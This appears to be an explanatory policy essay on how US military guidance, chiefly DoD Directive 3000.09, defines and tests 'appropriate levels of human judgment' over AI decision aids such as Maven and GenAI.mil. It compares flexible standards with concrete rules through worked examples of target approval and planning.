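# Human judgment in military guidance on AI-assisted decisions

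## The kinds of military guidance and what makes guidance testable

Military guidance on AI-assisted decisions is the law, policy, doctrine and technical rules by which armed forces tell their members how to use software that helps them decide. Nearly all of it calls for some form of human judgment, which is difficult for an instructor to teach or an inspector to verify. An instructor can grade a soldier on clearing a jammed rifle because the army has written down the steps, the time allowed and what counts as failure. Whether armed forces have written anything comparable about judging the output of an AI system is an open question, and the answer differs between kinds of text. The United States has published the most. NATO, Britain and China also have texts, with different purposes.

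### How far each kind of text binds

The American system has many layers, and the same sentence about human judgment carries different weight in each. In rough order of authority, with the lower rows differing more in function than in rank:

| Kind of text | Who issues it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, or states by treaty | Everyone it covers, the president included |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president | Executive agencies, within the limits of statute |
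| Directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The whole department; sets policy and assigns responsibilities |
| Instruction | Usually the senior official for the subject | The organisations it covers; sets policy or explains how to carry it out |
| Policy memo | Often the secretary or deputy secretary | Can set policy at once, outside the usual drafting process |
| Strategy | The secretary or a senior official | States goals; binds where it orders a named office to do something |
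| Doctrine | The Joint Staff and the services | Authoritative, but commanders apply it with judgment |
| Training publication | The services | Fixes what units practise and what evaluators grade |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies and defence offices | Manufacturers, once a contract cites it |

The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, has rules for the documents it issues. Its *DoD Issuances Standards* (2020) limits directives to 12 pages, instructions to 50 and manuals to 100. Only directives and instructions may establish policy, and directives leave out procedures, such as the steps a soldier must follow. A broad sentence in a directive may therefore be proper, provided that a manual or training publication below it supplies the content. A fair test of a directive is whether a lower-level document does so.

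Much of the department's AI guidance has come through memorandums, plans and strategies. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the instruction that governs the whole issuance system, the secretary's policy memorandums can establish policy without the normal coordination and review. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the main AI texts. The secretary adopted ethical principles for AI by memorandum in February 2020, and the deputy secretary reaffirmed them by memorandum in May 2021. An implementation plan with 64 lines of effort followed in 2022, then a strategy for data and AI in 2023. The newest text, the AI strategy of January 2026, is also a memorandum, which Breaking Defense described as six pages long and built around seven priority projects. Such texts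 announce a direction quickly, but the 2022 plan left most of the execution to the services and agencies, so a soldier's actual duties depend on what they wrote afterwards.

Vagueness also weakens a text's legal force. A service member who violates a lawful general order or regulation can face a court-martial, but under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a regulation that gives only general guidelines may not be enforceable in that way.

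An executive order can change the terms agencies use without changing the law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the order changes no statute, that agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, and that only Congress can alter the legal definition of AI. On 13 November, DoD renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI across the department, the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs continue, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that existing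 AI regulations also remain in force. The main AI guidance predates the change, so readers still need to know the name CDAO. The name "Department of War" has a similar status. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes it as a secondary designation under an executive order, and formally changing the department's name would take an act of Congress.

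### Decision aids and weapon systems

A decision aid is software that gives a person information, estimates or recommendations but, unlike a weapon system, does not itself apply force. The best-known American text on human judgment, DoD Directive 3000.09, concerns autonomy in weapon systems, so it may not cover a planning tool that never releases a munition, even if much depends on what the tool displays.

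The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for DoD, is close to the limit of what counts as a decision aid. GAO describes Maven as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video and directing analysts to unusual activity, which is plainly the work of a decision aid. Tom's Hardware reported in *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* that Maven also contains an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes the weapons platform and the munition for each target. The recommender does not fire, so by the definition it is still a decision aid, but the person who accepts its proposal is deciding about force.

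That person may not have much time. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If those 20 people handled 1,000 recommendations an hour, which nobody claims they did, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

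### How widely DoD uses these tools

GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), opened in December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, puts the June figure at about 43 percent of the workforce. In September another official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that roughly half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a claim that exceeded Mazol's total. A weekly figure cannot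 exceed the total, so the officials must have counted different things or one of them was wrong. Use is clearly widespread, but the exact number of users is uncertain. None of these counts measures the quality of the work, which Rogelberg considers unproven.

DoD first offered GenAI.mil for back-office functions and other tasks, but its uses have since widened. By April 2026, staff had used it to build 100,000 agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Mazol said that the department would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks. CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, a search tool for policy documents, would move to GenAI.mil in late June, so soldiers may now be able to use the platform to look up DoD's rules on AI use.

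Maven has grown at a similar pace from a smaller base. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the Marines had already replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Such software therefore handles some of the reports that go into a plan as well as the planning itself.

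With so many users, the common errors people make with machines become a practical concern. One source of error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow bad advice or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Calibrated reliance, sometimes called appropriate reliance, means following a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A planner who rejects everything the tool produces is no better calibrated than one who accepts everything, so counting overrides is not enough to show good judgment.

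### Five questions for a sentence of guidance

A requirement is testable if a trainer or inspector can work out from it who must do what, when, how well, and how anyone would know. Five questions bring this out:

1. Who must act?
2. What observable act must that person perform?
3. Under which conditions?
4. To what level?
5. How does someone check it?

Two invented examples show how the questions apply. The vague one reads: "Personnel will apply appropriate human judgment when using AI-generated products." The concrete one reads: "Before briefing a course of action from an AI tool, the planner opens the source of every estimate the recommendation depends on, writes down the source's date and marks any source older than 48 hours. The chief of staff compares the list with the sources."

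| Question | Vague sentence | Concrete sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Anyone who uses such a product | The planner |
| What act? | None that another person could see | Opens each source, writes down its date, marks the old ones |
| Which conditions? | Any use of an AI product | Before briefing a plan from an AI tool |
| What level? | "Appropriate" | Every estimate behind the recommendation; a limit of 48 hours |
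| What check? | None | The chief of staff compares the list with the sources |

Two examiners could watch the same planner, give opposite grades, and both cite the vague sentence in support. They would have little to argue about with the concrete sentence. DoD can write rules that concretely. For example, it limits directives to 12 pages, and an office that wants more must justify the length and ask the Directives Division for a waiver.

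A rule can pass the test and still be a bad rule. The 48-hour limit is arbitrary, because a month-old survey of a riverbank may still be sound and a four-hour-old report on a tank column may be worthless. A planner could also open every source, write down every date, and then recommend a foolish plan. The five questions establish only whether people can train for a requirement and inspect against it. Separate evidence is needed to show that the required act is the right one, and some drafters leave their wording open on purpose because they doubt that any fixed act will suit every case.

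### An invented case: the bridge

A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, is preparing an attack. Its staff asks a language-model tool for courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares before the commander chooses one. The tool returns three and recommends one. In the recommended plan, the brigade's artillery cuts a bridge, and the main force passes the crossing before enemy armour can use it again. The plan rests on an estimate, taken from a week-old report, that the enemy needs 36 hours to repair the bridge. The staff can open the report with one click, but the page that compares the three plans does not show the report's date.

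The case is hypothetical but plausible. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that already embeds with units and builds tools for them on GenAI.mil and Maven. With soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, it produced an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

To exercise judgment, the planner would find out what the recommendation depends on. The planner would check the report's date and ask the intelligence section whether enemy engineers have moved in the past week. If no answer comes in time, the planner can still compare the three plans again using a repair time of 12 hours. If the same plan still comes out ahead, the age of the report matters little. If another plan does better, the brigade is about to base its attack on that one number.

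The chief of staff (the executive officer in an American brigade) has a different task from the planner and less time for it. Repeating the planner's work would defeat the purpose of having a staff. It is more useful to ask which assumption would make the plan fail if it were false, and who has confirmed that assumption. The chief of staff then decides whether to send the plan to the commander as it stands, send it with a warning, or hold it while a drone looks at the far bank.

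The commander may see only a map, three arrows and the words "36 hours". Judgment at this level means weighing what the brigade gains from the faster plan against what happens to it if the bridge reopens early. The commander could accept the risk, choose another course, or keep a reserve near the crossing. But the commander can make an informed choice only if someone has passed on how old the figure is, and each of the three people can easily assume that one of the others has checked.

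Under the vague sentence, the planner could claim to have complied by reading the output and finding it plausible, the chief of staff by trusting an experienced planner, and the commander by picking one of three plans. Under the concrete sentence, the week-old report would be on the planner's list with a mark beside it, and an inspector could later identify a missing mark as a failure. That sentence gives the commander no duty. Deciding how much to risk on a doubtful figure is the hardest part of the case to turn into an observable act, and it is the part that guidance on human judgment is most often meant to address.

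## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from US Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems. DoD first issued the directive on 21 November 2012, and the latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, DoD must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Many of the directive's other provisions are more concrete.

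### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects its targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of tank is too broad to count as one.

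Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can work this way. In a submission to the UN, the United States explained that DoD wrote its definition of autonomous weapons to describe systems like the Phalanx, which navies have used for decades. The definition depends on what people rely on the machine to do, regardless of how advanced its software is, so it can include an old gun with no machine learning. A language model that only gives advice is not a weapon, even if it is very capable.

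In public debate, people more often use the terms "human in the loop", where a person must start or approve each action, and "human on the loop", where the system acts and a person monitors it and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones. Officials also mix these terms with the directive's. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a DoD official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase, and it allows for weapons that need no operator input after activation.

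### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision kept the central phrase. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office, called the revision "not a major policy change". DoD attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment in its announcement, carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

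Several provisions around the phrase changed, and some became tighter. The 2012 text required weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe that matched the intentions of commanders and operators. The 2023 text adds a geographic area and other limits. The 2012 text defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition drops the reference to damage, so a shot at the wrong aircraft now counts even if it misses. The rule on interfaces now includes the example of a display that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

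The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when it was published, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition uses only "operator", but this change is less important than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The revision also added DoD's 2020 AI ethical principles and set up a working group to support senior reviews of new weapons, but it did not define "appropriate".

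### The phrase, word by word

The phrase "designed to allow" puts the duty on the people who develop the weapon. A weapon can satisfy it even if the officer using it approves every target without thinking. The officer's duty comes from another paragraph, which requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). The first of the AI ethical principles, which the directive reprints, also directs personnel to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care. These duties on personnel are no more specific than the duty on design. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate bill would require DoD to ensure that personnel actually exercise the judgment.

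The phrase *commanders and operators* names two roles without dividing the work between them. A commander might decide that a ship should defend itself automatically in a certain area, and an operator might then decide when to stop the system. The phrase does not specify which of them must notice that a civilian aircraft has entered the area.

The policy does not define "appropriate levels". Its glossary covers 17 terms, including "fielding" and "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The plural "levels" at least makes clear that the drafters expected the amount of judgment to vary.

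The phrase "over the use of force" covers more than individual shots. A person can exercise judgment by deciding whether to activate a weapon, where, for how long and against what kind of target. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. The operator cannot judge the merits of a target they do not know about, so in such cases their judgment has to concern the limits set beforehand.

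### How the United States explained "appropriate"

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest official explanation of "appropriate". It describes the term as flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, operational settings and even functions of the same weapon. The United States repeated this explanation almost word for word after the 2023 revision, so it still applies to the current text.

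The appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes low. According to the paper, a machine can be much faster and more accurate than a human gunner against an incoming missile. The paper also makes clear that DoD deliberately chose to allow weapons whose programming makes "decisions" related to targeting under the directive.

The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but presses the approval button by reflex each time it recommends a strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator time to understand the wider situation. The paper also describes an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot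 would have wanted.

The button example is the closest the American explanation comes to a test. It identifies one way to fail, but an inspector would struggle to apply it. Two operators may each approve 50 recommendations in a row, one by reflex and the other after checking that each was sound, and their approval records would look the same. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to insert some bad recommendations or ask the operators to explain their decisions. The paper describes no such procedure and gives no scale for deciding how much judgment a particular weapon needs.

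### The directive's concrete duties

The rest of the directive is more useful to a trainer or inspector. The table applies the five questions to the directive's main duties.

| Duty | Who? | What act? | Which conditions? | What level? | What check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The service or agency developing the weapon | Tests hardware and software, and tests again after changes | Realistic operations against an enemy who adapts | "Sufficient confidence" | DoD's operational test director, for weapons under that office's oversight |
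| Interface | The same service or agency | Shows the system's status and gives procedures for switching functions on and off | Use by trained operators | "Readily understandable" | Senior officials, if the weapon needs their review |
| Training | The heads of the services and certain other organisations | Certify that operators have had training; review the training periodically | Realistic operations, including enemy countermeasures | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The certification, and senior officials if the weapon needs their review |
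| Senior review | Three named officials at each stage | Approve or refuse the weapon | Before formal development and again before fielding | Seven findings at each stage | The approval exists or it does not |
| Use | Combatant commanders, who lead forces in a region or for a function | Use the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval | Any operation | Consistency with that approval | None stated |

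Most of the gaps in the directive concern the level each requirement must meet. It sets no number for "readily understandable," for example, but a test team could. To use invented figures, the team might require 19 out of 20 trained operators to say correctly, within five seconds, whether the weapon is about to fire on its own. The directive allows such a standard. It also gives the under secretary for research and engineering a part in establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

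Training is harder to fix this way. The services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. An instructor can test operators' knowledge of the capabilities, doctrine and procedures. But to certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment, the instructor must already know what appropriate judgment is for that weapon, which the directive doesn't specify.

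The drafters evidently expected other documents to fill some of these gaps. The directive requires the CDAO and the under secretary to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the AI ethical principles into practice. The first principle concerns judgment and care, so those requirements have to cover the vaguest part of the policy.

Senior review is the most testable duty. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They verify that the design has the capabilities needed for human judgment. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the officials verify that the weapon, its interface and its training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. An outsider could watch such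 a demonstration, but the officials still decide what counts as enough.

Many weapons never go through this review. The directive exempts four kinds:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel, meaning equipment, not people;
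- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

A new weapon also needs no review if an earlier approval covers it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The requirements for design, testing and training still apply under an exemption or waiver, but nobody at that level has to confirm that the developer has met them.

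### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and unguided or manually guided munitions. The exclusion of non-weapons matters most for decision aids. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to its operator or ranks targets already selected. The directive therefore covers these functions when they are built into a missile launcher, but probably not when they run on a laptop in a headquarters, even though the officer sees the same list.

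Suppose a target-recommendation tool like Maven's proposes a vehicle as a target and a guided missile to hit it. An officer accepts, and a crew fires. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, so the directive covers it but exempts it from senior review. The directive doesn't cover the tool. If the officer accepts the recommendation by reflex, the missile's design still allows human judgment. The failure is in how the officer used the tool, and the directive sets no requirements for the tool's interface or testing. It does require the officer to take appropriate care, as someone directing the use of a semi-autonomous weapon. But if DoD connected the tool to the launcher and removed the officer's approval, the combination would become an autonomous weapon, and an attack on a vehicle with people in it would need approval from the senior officials.

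Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter on 12 June how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations from decision aids. The current directive has requirements for both kinds of weapon.

The brigade's language-model tool compares plans, so the directive does not cover it. The directive also does not cover unguided artillery shells fired at the bridge. It would cover guided munitions that home in on the bridge, but that would not help the planner, because the weapon would hit exactly what the commander meant it to hit. The error is in the repair estimate, and it most endangers the brigade's own soldiers on the road. An attack that goes wrong in this way is not an "unintended engagement", and even perfect judgment about whether to shell the bridge would not reveal the age of the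 report.

A ship's crew expecting a missile attack can switch a Phalanx defensive gun to automatic. The gun then selects and engages incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. It is a supervised autonomous weapon, exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against a sudden attack by materiel. People use their judgment to decide whether to switch it on, where it may fire, and when to switch it off.

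A captain can turn those decisions into orders that an examiner could check: who may select automatic mode, which sectors are closed to fire, and which radar contact requires the crew to stop the gun. Instructors can then send a simulated friendly aircraft towards the ship and time the crew's response. The 2018 American paper cites studies of Patriot air-defence missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent such mistakes. People have less say over each shot here than in the other two cases, but their duties are the easiest to write down and practise.

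### The ordered update and the argument over definitions

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the national security agencies. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment. It holds commanders accountable, but the obligations named in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy rather than decisions about force. Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers all AI that these agencies adopt, so its general requirements extend to planning and targeting aids.

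The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. DoD may have revised the directive without publishing the new version. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Gallego warned in his letter that a 90-day deadline for the update might not leave enough time to analyse the dangers, and asked what would protect American troops if DoD shortened testing or limited human judgment. Horowitz is less worried. He writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Nguyen, that people already expected an update and that a document under so much public scrutiny could be easier to understand, but that everything depends on what the new text contains.

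The Just Security article proposes fixes to the definitions, and its best example concerns the "specific target group". In it, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended to break off or get more input from the operator. If the drones have tracked the original vehicles throughout, they are arguably still attacking the group the operator selected, but if they search the area for anything that looks like a tank, they are attacking a class of targets and the swarm is working as an autonomous weapon. The case is harder when a drone finds a single tank near the old position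 and cannot tell whether it belonged to the formation. The directive does not specify how certain the match must be or how old a sighting can be before an operator has to look again, though both limits could be set as numbers for a particular weapon.

The article also describes drones that could carry out a whole attack alone but whose users have a person approve each strike. Such a drone can meet the directive's definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its users intend it to do. A drone intended only for semi-autonomous use is exempt from senior review, but commanders may not use it autonomously without specific approval. The safeguard therefore depends on an order, which a commander could change more quickly than an engineer could change the drone.

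Finally, the article proposes accounting for AI agents that gather information and suggest courses of action. Extending the directive to all such software would bring ordinary staff tools under rules written for weapons. A narrower update might cover only software that proposes a specific target. The directive would then cover the brigade's tool because it proposed shelling a bridge, but a review of only the target choice could still miss the age of the repair estimate.

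## Flexible standards or concrete rules

A standard such as "drive carefully" leaves a court to decide afterwards what careful driving would have been on that road in that weather. With a rule such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", the driver knows what is required before setting out. DoD's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a standard. Critics want rules to replace it, or at least rules that specify what it requires.

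### Open texture and the cost of rules

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained that drafters cannot settle every case in advance, because they cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in the cases they fail to foresee. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture.

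Even a concrete rule has doubtful cases of this kind. Suppose a rule requires the planner in the bridge case to open the source of every estimate, and the planner asks the language model to summarise the week-old report. It is unclear whether this counts as opening the report.

Hart also described two options for lawmakers when cases vary too much for one rule. They can set a general standard and have a specialised body write detailed rules for each industry, or they can require reasonable care and let courts decide what that means case by case. Courts seldom rule on an officer's use of software, and investigations of strikes often stay classified, so there are few published decisions to clarify a military standard and its meaning develops slowly. DoD therefore has to rely mainly on specialised bodies, such as the services and program offices, to write the detailed rules.

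In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write because someone has to work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to apply because each person who acts under it, and each official who judges them, has to work out its content again. If a rule costs R to write and a standard S, and each use of the standard costs d more than a use of the rule, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds (R − S) / d. Rules are therefore the cheaper choice where similar cases come up often.

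If, to use invented figures, a rule took 2,000 staff hours to write and a standard took 100, but each use of the standard took five minutes longer, the rule would save time overall after 22,800 uses. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the Iran campaign, so a rule about approving targets would have made up the extra drafting time in 67 days. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users had to decide once a day whether an output needed checking, a rule on that would make up the time on the first day.

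A rule is worth the effort of drafting only when the cases it covers are alike. Checking a report's date is much the same task every time, so a rule suits it. How much a commander should risk on a doubtful repair estimate depends on the bridge, the enemy and the purpose of the attack, and a rule detailed enough to cover all that might never justify the work of writing it.

### The case for an open standard

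American officials have defended the open phrase mainly by arguing that weapons and settings vary. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they said that even two functions of the same weapon may need different levels of judgment. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, similarly warned against defining control so strictly that soldiers have hardly ever had it, because that would rule out ordinary weapons as well as new ones. Variety is a reason not to set one rule for the whole department, but a ship's captain can still write firm rules for one gun in one sector, as in the Phalanx case.

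Defenders also argue that a fixed rule becomes outdated as technology changes. If DoD had written a rule for image-recognition software in 2022, it would probably not have covered the agents that its staff now build on language models. However, DoD can revise its rules, and the president has ordered a yearly review of Directive 3000.09. A standard can also become outdated without anyone noticing. If tools get faster and officers keep pace with them, officers may come to accept a briefer check as "appropriate" while the wording stays the same.

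The law of war offers another argument for flexible standards, though the way armed forces apply it supports putting concrete rules beneath them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the duties of parties to a conflict, who must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. If commanders may weigh civilian deaths against military advantage without a formula, it seems odd to demand one for checking software. Yet armed forces supplement these legal standards with no-strike lists and rules of engagement, and they send a strike to a higher officer for approval when they expect more civilian harm.

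The last argument for flexible standards is that commanders answer for results, so they should choose the means. This fits military habit, but results are a poor measure of judgment. A commander may get across the bridge safely without ever asking how old the repair estimate is, or may ask, keep a reserve, attack and still lose. Later accountability also doesn't help a lieutenant who has to know today how much checking is enough.

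### The case for concrete rules

Much of the pressure for firmer wording comes from supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, by which it meant more than a person's nominal presence. Human Rights Watch adopted the term. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has asked for specific prohibitions and limits.

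Human Rights Watch has criticised the American policy for leaving "appropriate" undefined. Courts find drivers and surgeons negligent under "reasonable care", and medical schools teach judgment through cases, so the strongest version of the complaint, that nobody can breach, train for or audit an undefined term, goes too far. But courts and medical schools can draw on many decided cases that show what the words require, and users of military decision aids have very few.

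"Meaningful" is no more definite than "appropriate", so the campaigners have also had to explain what their term requires. In 2016, Article 36 listed predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations are easier to turn into orders because they include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack, some of which a planner can specify in minutes and grid squares.

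Time pressure is another reason for rules. An officer with a queue of recommendations tends to check each one less, and automation bias makes this feel safe. A required step protects the check when the officer is tired and headquarters staff are in a hurry. When a missile is incoming, though, an extra human step may be the greatest danger to the crew. In slower settings, officers under pressure can still perform the step without thinking, for example by opening a source and closing it unread.

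Advocates of rules also point out that governments interpret open terms to suit themselves. The United States reads its own phrase as allowing weapons that need no operator input after activation, and China has proposed a ban so narrow that it excludes any weapon a person can switch off. Precise wording would make violations easier to identify, which may be one reason some governments resist it. A government could still refuse to sign, or define the terms to exclude its own weapons.

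### A 20-second approval and an hourly limit

Suppose an officer sees a recommended target, a vehicle, and approves it after 20 seconds. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed the outlet's account of how it used such systems.

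Under the American standard, 20 seconds may be enough if the officer has studied the vehicle for an hour and only needs to confirm that nothing has changed, or if the vehicle is a tank firing on friendly troops. It is almost certainly too little if the officer is seeing a van in a busy street for the first time.

A rule that every approval take at least 60 seconds would show whether the officer had complied but little about whether they had checked the target, because they could wait without checking anything. A better rule would require the officer to open the latest image, record its time and compare the location with the no-strike list. A test team could then time trained officers doing these steps properly. If the fastest needs 90 seconds, an officer who approved an unfamiliar target in 20 seconds cannot have completed them properly.

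Suppose a headquarters lets each officer approve no more than 12 targets an hour, or one every five minutes. At 20 seconds each, the same officer could approve 180. If Maven produced 1,000 recommendations an hour and the headquarters wanted to approve them all, the limit would require 84 officers, while the 18th Airborne Corps' cell had 20 people. The limit would matter mostly in surges. The Iran campaign averaged about 14 targets struck an hour, and two approving officers on duty at a time could have kept up with that, though rejected recommendations would have added to their work.

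The limit could also do harm during a surge, when the thirteenth target may be a rocket launcher about to fire at a town. The rule would need an exception for imminent attacks, and officers might apply that exception too broadly. Targets differ in how much thought they need, and twelve tanks in one column in the desert may need less than one house. An officer could approve all twelve targets in four minutes and still comply with the limit.

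Even so, the hourly limit on approvals has an advantage over an instruction to take care, because it applies to the headquarters that sets the pace as well as to the officer who has to keep up. A commander who wants more approvals must assign more people, and an inspector can check compliance by counting approvals in the log. A flexible standard would let the commander adjust the workload to the targets, but the commander also has reasons to keep the pace high.

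The number 12 should come from testing rather than intuition. Trainers could mix false recommendations into an exercise and vary the hourly load to find the point at which officers start to miss the false ones.

### Standards with factors, presumptions or examples

Drafters can keep a standard and add guidance on how to apply it. One model is the amended protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol requires "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians, which is a standard, and then lists circumstances to consider, such as a minefield's long-term effect on local people, the possibility of fences or warnings, and the available alternatives. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, it also sets a numerical rule that no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within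 30 days. States thus accepted a numerical rule alongside a standard where they could agree on what to measure.

The same methods would work for target approvals. The wording in this table is invented.

| Form | Possible wording | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed factors | "Consider the age of the sighting, the civilians nearby, the time available and the tool's known errors." | Gives the factors no weights, so two careful officers can disagree |
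| Presumption | "An approval in under 90 seconds counts as unreviewed unless the log shows earlier study of the target." | Officers may wait out the clock or pad the log |
| Worked examples | "Adequate: rechecking a target studied that morning. Inadequate: approving a van at first sight because the tool ranks it highly." | New cases may resemble none of the examples |

A presumption suits the 20-second approval best because it gives the inspector a starting point and lets the officer who studied the vehicle for an hour prove it. It also forces the headquarters to keep a useful log. Examples suit training better, since an instructor can show students a borderline case and ask which example it resembles. A list of factors is the easiest form for a committee to agree on, but it probably helps an officer with little time the least, because it sets out what to consider but not when to stop.

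### The UN talks and the November 2026 review conference

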